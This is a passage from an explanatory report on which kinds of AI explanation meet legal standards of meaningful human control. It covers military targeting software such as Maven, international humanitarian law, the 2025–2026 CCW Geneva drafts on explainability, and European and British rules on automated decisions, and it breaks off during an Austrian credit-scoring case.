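# Which AI Explanations Satisfy Legal Standards for Meaningful Human Control

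## What human control and explanation mean here

Meaningful human control is the idea that a person must understand what a machine does, decide on it and be able to stop it, well enough to take responsibility for it. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and writers on medicine and automated driving now use it too. Some laws and draft treaties also require the system to be explainable to the person in charge. AI researchers produce several different kinds of explanation, and whether any of them meets a given requirement depends on what that person needs to know.

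An officer might watch live drone video in which software has drawn a yellow box around a truck and labelled it a military vehicle. The officer can reject the label or approve it, which puts the truck forward as a target. This is close to how American forces use the Maven Smart System, their main AI targeting platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that image-recognition models mark potential targets with such a box and human analysts check the labels. A user can then compare the available means of attack by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the strike from the same screen. Maven is a decision-support system, so it makes recommendations and leaves the formal decision to a person. But after talking to Palantir, which makes the software, Rozouvan wrote in Janes's *Special Report* (2026) that the company can automate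 elements of its platform until a human only approves the target and the system links sensor to weapon.

For the approval to be a judgement, the officer needs at least some information that could have led to a refusal. It would help to know which part of the image produced the label, such as a gun barrel or the muddy track behind the truck, and how often the software is right about trucks in this terrain and light. The officer also needs to know how old the picture is, who is standing near the truck and what the weapon would do to them, and no account of how the software works can supply that. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) divides the checking of a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in law and settling on the particular person or object. An explanation of the model bears mainly on reliability, and a truck whose make is labelled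 correctly may still be carrying refugees.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in April 2013. British ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note nevertheless described it as "only a small technical step" from an aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires on its own sensor data, and held that such an attack could be lawful. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) replied that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so promising "human control" rules out very little. It called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information, including why any specific object has come up as a target.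 A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. The first requirement means that the officer's question about the yellow box has been part of the idea from the start.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly and lost some of its original meaning. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit Article 36 with its first use and describe it as a major theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014. That same year, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some now meant control over weapon systems in general, while others meant control over certain critical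 functions.

Horowitz and Scharre feared that without a definition, "meaningful human control" would be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Their definition requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and a tested weapon with a trained operator. They also insisted that any definition fit weapons already in use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, but they believe the pilot still has meaningful control. If they are right, meaningful control does not require seeing the target with one's own eyes.

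Some of the vagueness was deliberate. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016), the latter the managing partner of Article 36, used "meaningful" mainly to signal that states still had to work out together what the term requires. They specified only two points: a machine that applies force with no human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses a fire button on a computer's cue, without understanding, is not in control.

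Nine years later Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), still found no clear and enforceable standard. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening.) Zamani attributes part of the confusion to the 2013 paper, which presents meaningful human control first as something a government should commit to and then as the test for which weapons it should not develop. That criticism seems weak, since a commitment to human control goes together with a ban on weapons that don't allow it, and Article 36 made that connection itself. The complaint about enforcement is harder to answer, because an official could not tell from the 2013 text whether a coloured patch over the truck counts as information on "why".

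States still disagree on the wording. At the Geneva talks in March 2026, over 70 states backed a binding standard of human control, but the United States rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Mako and Al-Thani, *Human Responsibility Retained*, Lieber Institute, 2026).

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), is the fullest attempt to explain what the phrase "meaningful human control" means. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends that process to include machines and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

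Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If those facts had been different, the output would have been different too. Their example is a program that correctly sorts all its photographs of wolves and huskies, but does so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures it learned from. It will label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, software that had learned to recognise army yards would label the officer's truck correctly, but would give the same label to a baker's van parked there.

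Tracking does not guarantee good conduct. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack and gets the intended result has control of the weapon, and is therefore to blame.

Tracing requires that the system's conduct lead back to at least one human, among those who design or use it, who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. In that case nobody satisfies the condition, even if an officer has signed the approval form.

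Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a designer or commander, rather than the operator at the screen, to be the person in control, provided that the two conditions hold. Other scholars, including Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. If Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right, the person who needs an explanation can also be a designer or commander.

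Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that reasons do not always favour one course of action, so "respond to the relevant reasons" may leave a system with no definite instruction. Kozlovski also asks in passing whether understanding a system's capabilities means knowing how it typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic, which matters more for explanations. The framework leaves this open so that it can fit different settings. Good test records and good training could satisfy the condition if knowing typical behaviour is enough, but very few people could satisfy it for a modern neural network if they must understand the inner logic.

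### How a network turns a picture into a label

To a neural network a photograph is a long list of numbers, which record how bright each point is in each colour. The numbers pass through layers of simple units. In a common design, each unit multiplies every number it receives (x) by a weight (w), adds up the results together with a fixed offset (b), and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

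output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The next layer does the same with these outputs, and so on to the last layer, which produces one score for each possible label. A standard formula then converts the scores into shares that add up to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the scores are 4 for "military vehicle", 2 for "civilian lorry" and 0 for "empty ground", the shares are about 87%, 12% and 2%, and the screen shows "military vehicle, 87%". Only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether the software is right in 87 of every 100 such cases, because the 87% is calculated from the scores alone.

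Nobody chooses the weights, which start out random. During training, the developers give the network photographs with known labels. A program measures how far the network's answer is from the right one and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this a very large number of times. As OpenAI puts it in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the developers design the training but not the particular behaviours that come out of it.

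A programmer writing the rule by hand might have typed "if the vehicle has tracks and a turret, label it military." A reviewer could find that line, think of an exception and correct it. The trained network contains no such line. Whatever it uses to detect a turret is spread across a great many weights, and many of the same weights help to detect other things. Anyone who has the file can print out every weight, but nothing in it labels what each weight does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) states that "we still understand very little" about how neural networks work.

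Some models that learn from data are easier to read than others. A decision tree, for example, shows the sequence of conditions that leads to each result. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) recommends such simple models because they are easier to check, though it grants that complex ones may be more accurate. Its claim that developers must design explainability in from the start and cannot add it afterwards is too strong as a general rule. Several methods can explain a finished network, though how good those explanations are is a separate question.

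### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. On the officer's screen, the scores might appear as a coloured patch over the truck's roof, or over the road behind it.

A confidence report is a number, a range or a set of options that expresses a system's confidence in its output, like the 87% above. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the system has been right.

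A circuit is a set of components inside the model, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. *Zoom In* (2020) set out this approach. For the truck, a circuit might run from units that react to straight edges, through others that react to wheels and gun barrels, to the score for "military vehicle".

Written reasons are the text a language model produces to explain how it reached its answer, including its visible reasoning. For example, the officer might read next to the yellow box that the vehicle carries a rocket launcher.

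That last sentence could be true of the truck but have nothing to do with why the label appeared. The explanation would then lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output.

### Who needs the explanation

Roff and Moyes argue that human control has to operate before, during and after the use of a weapon. Different people act at each stage, and they want different things from an explanation.

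| Person | When | What the explanation is for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | While building the system | Finding the cause of errors and repairing them |
| Certifier | Before the system enters use | Judging whether the evidence supports the intended use |
| Commander | When planning an operation | Deciding where to use the system, and within what limits |
| Operator | At the moment of decision | Accepting or refusing one particular output |
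| Affected person | After the decision | Learning the grounds and contesting them |
| Investigator | After harm or a complaint | Establishing what happened and who answers for it |

A hiring case that Kozlovski adapts from Kevin Baum and colleagues involves several of them. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects an applicant named April because an accredited hiring system recommended rejecting her, and that recommendation came from a bias against Black women. When he made the decision, Herbert needed some sign that he should distrust the recommendation. April needs grounds that she can challenge. A panel investigating her complaint needs a record of what the system produced and what Herbert did with it. Whoever accredited the system should have seen how it treated different groups of applicants. One sentence on Herbert's screen could hardly meet all these needs. In the drone case, the truck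 driver will probably never receive an explanation, so an investigator would have to ask for one.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators must check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult. An operator who could not have found a fault may be blameless, and responsibility then shifts back towards the designers.

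An operator who is able to check a machine's output may still accept it without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson described an army artillery targeter who distrusted the Maven system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the machine had flagged each target. Her account does not show that any of those targets was wrong, and accepting the output of a system that is nearly always right can be sensible. It becomes bias when the operator would have accepted a wrong target just as readily, however accurate the system is.

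*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual causes: operators know too little, have too little time, are influenced by how a screen presents information, and tend to accept what an automated system offers. An explanation can help operators who know too little, but it takes time to read, and a persuasive one may make them even more likely to accept what the system offers. Researchers therefore test explanations on operators as well as on models.

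## What the law of war and the Geneva talks ask a commander to know

Armed forces that use AI to find targets already have duties of inquiry under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. None of these duties mentions AI or explanations. The most detailed list of them is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and monitors respect for it, regards its main rules on attack as customary law that binds every state.

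### Checking the target and the expected harm

Article 57 of the protocol, on precautions in attack, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The attacking side must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

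The officer who sees a yellow box around a truck therefore needs to know what the truck is and, if it is a civilian model, whether the enemy is using it for military purposes at that moment. The label helps only with the first question. The officer also needs to know how far to trust the label, and a general accuracy figure is not enough. Suppose the software flags 90% of military trucks and wrongly flags 10% of civilian ones. In an area with 100 military and 900 civilian trucks, it will flag 90 of each, so half the yellow boxes will be wrong. On a road that carries only military traffic, the same software will raise no false alarms.

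Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. A protocol on landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that hosts the Geneva talks, defines these as precautions that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, both humanitarian and military. The duty therefore grows with the time and means available. A ship's crew with seconds to stop an incoming missile need not study why the radar classified it as one. But a headquarters that plans a strike over two days and can call up the software's record on similar trucks would struggle to argue that checking the record was not feasible. If explanation tools become quick and dependable, commanders may have to use them even if Article 57 does not change.

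A commander estimates civilian harm mostly from information outside the software. This is harder with an autonomous weapon, because the weapon selects what to strike and when. The commander has to know what else in the area could match the target profile and how long the weapon will keep searching.

To cancel an attack, the officer needs up-to-date information and a working way to stop the weapon. It also helps to know why the software classified the truck as military. If the software relied on what looked like a gun barrel, and a later image shows a pipe, the officer knows at once that the classification no longer has a basis.

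### The reasonable commander

Courts judge such decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway. The Soviet pursuit he feared never came, but the judges accepted that he could honestly have thought the danger urgent. The Yugoslavia tribunal set out the standard for civilian harm in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

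This standard excuses honest mistakes and allows commanders to rely on equipment without knowing how it works inside, as pilots rely on radar. A commander who never asked for the test results has a weaker defense. If those results showed that the software misidentifies buses as missile launchers at dusk, a reasonably well-informed person would have known it.

States disagree about how much foresight the law requires. In Geneva on 2 September 2026, Israel read the requirement narrowly. It accepted that attackers must make reasonable efforts to assess the expected damage, using information reasonably available beforehand. But it denied that a weapon is lawful only if its effects can be anticipated, since unexpected things often happen in battle. Utrecht University agreed that IHL has no separate rule on predictability, but argued that the duties of precaution and proportionality depend on being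 able to foresee what an attack will do. Both statements come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic, unofficial transcripts that are reliable for the sense of a speech but not for its exact words.

Israel's argument is a good answer to a demand for certainty, but it does not help a commander who has no basis for any estimate. That commander cannot make the assessment that Israel itself accepts as a duty.

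### Reviewing a weapon before it enters use

Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewers need to know what the weapon is for, what it does to people and objects, and how closely its tests resembled the intended use. If the weapon uses software that learned from examples, they also need to know when that software fails. For example, if a network recognises army trucks by the yards they are parked in, testing it on more photographs of army yards will not reveal the fault. With an explanation that exposed this shortcut, the reviewers would know which further tests to order.

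Retraining poses a problem that was rare with older weapons, because a review of one version of the software may reveal little about the next. The drafts discussed in Geneva in September 2026 called for a further review when a modification has a substantial impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript, New Zealand objected that a state may need a review to find out whether the impact is substantial. The objection seems right for neural networks, because retraining can make a system perform worse in snow without changing its average score. The United States proposed instead that the trigger be whether the change could make the weapon unlawful or substantially alter the circumstances in which its use is lawful. Russia considered the whole clause redundant.

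Some targeting software may not be subject to these reviews, because lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system such as Maven counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Article 57 applies to the attack either way.

### The American directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new edition in January 2023. The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. American officials have long described "appropriate" as a flexible word whose meaning depends on the weapon, the target and the setting. They have also said that human judgement does not require manual control of every step.

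The 2023 edition has more on transparency than its predecessor. It requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and it calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. It also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, including traceability, which calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and for auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

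"Relevant personnel" can include engineers and test officials. The directive does not require a weapon to show its operator why it selected each target. A clear display, good training and thorough test records could satisfy much of the directive without explaining how the model produced a particular output. Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress, so a certifier has to work from the edition in force at the time of certification.

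### When opacity itself may break the law

Kwik and van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic Fog of War*, argued that existing legal duties can rule out some AI systems even though they don't mention AI. Armed forces want to automate complex tasks in chaotic environments, and the models that can handle such tasks tend to be opaque. Opacity makes it harder to foresee what a weapon will do and to explain afterwards what it did. Kwik and van Engers examined the legal requirements that apply during development, before deployment and after it, and found that these problems hinder compliance with key requirements so much that using a fully opaque system could violate IHL. They urged states to build in interpretability during development and to weigh transparency against performance.

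The argument is strong because it needs no new rule. A reviewer who cannot say when a weapon will fail cannot determine in which circumstances its use would be unlawful, and a commander who cannot foresee its effects cannot weigh the expected harm against the military advantage. A state that uses the weapon anyway breaches an existing duty.

However, much depends on the word "fully". Testers can run even an unreadable network on thousands of vehicles and count the errors, which gives a commander some basis for predicting how it will perform. But the tests may not match the battlefield, because an enemy has every reason to disguise vehicles or move them to unfamiliar places. An explanation is most valuable in that situation, because it may reveal that the software depends on something the enemy can change. Where the setting is narrow and the tests cover it well, as with a ship's defence against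 missiles over open sea, the law seems to allow a system whose inner workings remain obscure.

### One clause through the Geneva drafts

Many states wanted such requirements in writing. From 2024 to 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft called the rolling text. The result needed the approval of every party to the convention.

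If an officer personally approves every truck as a target, the system falls outside the scope of these drafts because an operator still intervenes. But that boundary may shift as platforms gain functions. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on 4 September 2026 that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A platform that could find and strike a target on its own might therefore meet the definition even if its owner always has a person approve the target.

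One clause in these drafts dealt directly with explanation, and the table summarizes its wording across the drafts. The dates for drafts from December 2025 on come from the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

| Date | Draft | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | An earlier rolling text | Effects that are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible |
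| 18 December 2025 | Rolling text | No such clause, but effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control |
| 7 July 2026 | Draft report, paragraph 39(c) | All four qualities again, with adequately predictable and reliable targeting functions |
| August 2026 | The chair's suggestions, numbered 40(c) | The same four qualities without "adequately", and predictable effects as well as predictable operation |
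| 3 September 2026 | Revised draft report, paragraph 39(c) | Adequately reliable operation, with "predictable" and "traceable" but without "explainable" |

The December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) no longer contained the clause, but it still prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. It also called for states to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and to ensure, through testing and through guidance and training for commanders and operators, that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. A state could do all of that with a good test programme and a good manual. Nothing in the December text clearly called for an explanation of why the software chose one object over another.

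By July the clause was back, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep it. In the ICRC's view, 39(c) and the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit together put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

### Does the law already require this?

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the clause on 2 September, in the morning session that the United Nations transcript covers. It argued that each of the four terms has its own function. The draft called for a human to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use would comply with IHL. People can make that determination only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and the determination is useful only if the weapon then behaves that way consistently (reliability). The draft also called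 for individual accountability and effective investigations, and Pakistan argued that neither could be achieved after an attack without traceability and explainability.

Brazil divided the terms the same way, and the ICRC described all four as a bridge to compliance with IHL. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, considered them central to meaningful human control because users need an adequate functional understanding of the system.

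The United States replied that IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It was willing to work with some of the terms if the text tied them to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. It proposed instead that states ensure, as appropriate, that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and use it in compliance with the rules on attack. States would do this through testing and evaluation, including simulations, to assess the weapon's reliability.

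No article of Additional Protocol I requires a commander to understand a weapon for its own sake, so the American objection is correct as a reading of the treaty. But under the American proposal, somebody must still be able to understand what the weapon will do. The United States would accept reliability tests alone as evidence of this, while Pakistan also wanted a way to reconstruct and explain what had happened.

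Ireland did not think the question of existing law should decide the matter. It called IHL a floor and pointed out that the CCW's landmine protocol already contains technical specifications beyond the general rules. It added that many of the disputed paragraphs use "should", which signals a recommendation. The landmine protocol is a good precedent against the claim that the CCW can only repeat existing law, though it cannot oblige a state to agree to more.

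### What the words mean

Russia found the terms unclear, both in meaning and in how states would apply them. It offered to help define them but said it would have trouble accepting a text that merely mentioned them. The United Arab Emirates supported predictability and reliability as aims. It noted that predictability, traceability and explainability have no unified technical or legal definition, and warned against treating them as absolute technical requirements. Its concern was that those in charge understand how the system operates well enough to make informed decisions. India was ready to work on "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", because it did not know what they would entail for the design of a weapon. China wanted to keep "reliable" and delete the other three terms to avoid interfering in the domestic affairs of states.

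The complaint about definitions has substance, since even supporters of the clause had different audiences in mind for an explanation. Pakistan argued that explainability serves accountability and investigation after an attack. Italy said that understanding how a system reaches an outcome helps its developers and users to find and correct biases. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, the United Kingdom wanted a system's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to those who make decisions about developing and using it. An engineer looking for bias and a commander choosing where to send a weapon would be unlikely to find the same explanation sufficient.

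The British delegation also said that "traceable", in technical usage, usually means that people can reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the decision logic behind its outputs, not that they can trace a weapon back to an accountable person. Because this is so close to explainability, the United Kingdom suggested dropping "traceable". The chair's revision the next day kept it and dropped explainability instead.

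Utrecht University thought the substance mattered more than the labels. It found that other paragraphs already covered predictability, reliability and explainability, for instance by asking that people understand a weapon's anticipated effects. They covered traceability least, so Utrecht proposed a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. An official could check compliance with that sentence far more easily than with the word "traceable".

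Nottingham University supplied the missing definitions on the afternoon of 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript. It defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and reliability as the probability that the weapon functions correctly. It defined predictability as reliably anticipating the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions, and explainability as understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions. These definitions answer much of Russia's complaint. But the explainability requirement could turn out to be modest, because its definition does not mention the causes of an output or the inside of the model, and a person might understand a weapon's behaviour and performance in this sense from test results alone.

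### How much is enough

Türkiye objected to the removal of "adequately". It argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and that nobody could guarantee it for any complex system, with or without a human operator. France similarly said that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary. Singapore and Japan also wanted a qualifier back in the text.

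This dispute was easier to settle than the others because the clause's defenders were not asking for certainty either. Norway thought no one reading the text in good faith would take it to require certainty, but was willing to consider a qualifier. Pakistan said the next day that it was not seeking absolute predictability.

Australia proposed the most useful measure, which is that a system should be sufficiently predictable and explainable to inform human judgement and to ensure that the weapon's functioning and effects comply with IHL. This specifies what the explanation has to be sufficient for, without which "sufficiently" would be as vague as "adequately". An assessor can then ask which judgement a particular commander has to make, and whether the explanation provides a basis for it. Total explainability would not be necessary, and even a detailed diagram of the network could be insufficient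 if it gave the commander no information about where the weapon is likely to fail.

Türkiye also raised the harder problem of which individual bears criminal responsibility when a system has identified, selected and engaged a target without human intervention, which it considered unsettled in law. The chair answered that the group had introduced terms such as traceability, predictability and reliability for that reason. The answer is only partly convincing, because good records can show which version of the software ran, who launched the weapon and what that person knew, but they don't settle whether the law should blame the commander, the developer or nobody.

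### From "explainable" to "can be understood"

The chair presented the revised draft on the morning of 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed language under IHL, while many others attached great importance to the paragraph. He said he had tried to bridge the gap by clarifying what the concepts require. The revised draft no longer included the word "explainable". Chile, Pakistan, Austria, Peru and Stop Killer Robots expressed regret or concern that afternoon, though Chile was still ready to join a consensus.

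Another change, to the opening of paragraph 39, drew less attention. The paragraph had asked states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The new draft asked them to ensure that people can understand these, because, the chair explained, actual understanding is difficult to ensure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept a person who is in a position to understand. But the new wording moves the burden away from the commander. A state could meet it by supplying a clear manual and a sound test report, even if the officer who launches the weapon has read neither.

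Opponents of the clause still objected to the shorter version. The United States preferred to delete 39(c) but was still willing to work with the concepts if states could find the time. Israel supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable" because it could not see what standard the word set or how it related to IHL. Türkiye welcomed the return of "adequately" before "reliable" but wanted a qualifier before "predictable" too. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru defended the remaining text. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with IHL, for example in assessing collateral damage, without being able to predict a weapon's effects. With six speakers still waiting, the chair set the clause aside for further work.

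The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) said the 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. The text was not yet public two days later, when The Express Tribune published AFP's report, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Public statements do not establish whether "predictable" and "traceable" were still in the text after that last night. The chair summarised the result for a preparatory committee the following week, as recorded in another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. He mentioned neither word, but a summary may leave out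 details. Austria complained at the same meeting that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Only the report itself, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, can settle the point. The numbering changed again on the final day and the clause may no longer be 39(c), so searching by subject is more reliable. Until the report is checked, "predictable" and "traceable" are safe to cite only as the wording of the 3 September draft.

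Their survival would not by itself make them binding. Paragraph 39 was a recommendation, and the group's mandate was to formulate elements without prejudging the nature of any future instrument. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Türkiye joined the consensus on the express understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. It added that references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL. A commander's enforceable duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm therefore still came from Article 57 and customary law.

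### The November mandate

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The conference works by consensus, so a large majority was not enough. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to agree on a mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia.

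Early on 21 November, the conference gave the experts a weaker mandate, under which states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny. Drafting will continue until 2028, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The experts are to recommend whether the text should be binding. Supporters of the word "explainable" can propose it again while drafting continues, but they will need the consent of the states that objected to it in September.

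## What European and British law count as real human involvement

Outside the military field, legislatures have written rules for automated decisions, and judges have begun to interpret them. The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles anyone subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

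The word "solely" lets organisations argue that the law does not apply because an employee approved the result. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide when an employee's involvement is real.

### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from the agency. SCHUFA told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors it used and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

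In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's calculation of a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to contract with someone. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally would not have the information to give one.

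A bank therefore cannot turn a score into mere advice by having an employee sign each refusal. But the judges did not define "strongly" as a percentage, so the law is unclear for a lender whose staff overturn one low score in five. A high rate of agreement with the score also does not show whether staff are carefully reviewing an accurate score or checking nothing.

According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner applied the reasoning to AI more widely on the day of the judgment, comparing credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people. On that view, the hiring system that recommended rejecting April may have made the decision itself if executives like Herbert almost always follow its recommendations.

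### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A British lender that decides applications without meaningful human involvement is therefore not automatically breaking the law, though restrictions remain, for example on the use of health data. The lender must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

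The data protection regulator, the ICO, explained the test in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria for the human reviewer, who should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
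- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person, before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the system does not count as human involvement either. The ICO is stricter here than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who allow a designer to be the person in control.

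In one ICO example that passes the test, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. An explanation of the system could help the manager meet the fourth and fifth criteria, but it cannot give the manager the authority to refuse.

In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). This is a better test than the agreement rate alone, but it requires evidence, so under the 2026 draft organisations should record how the human took part.

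The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The March text was a consultation draft, and the ICO also plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, so assessors should check for a later version.

### What an explanation must contain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that, despite the refusal, indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value.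 The expert also thought she should receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information.

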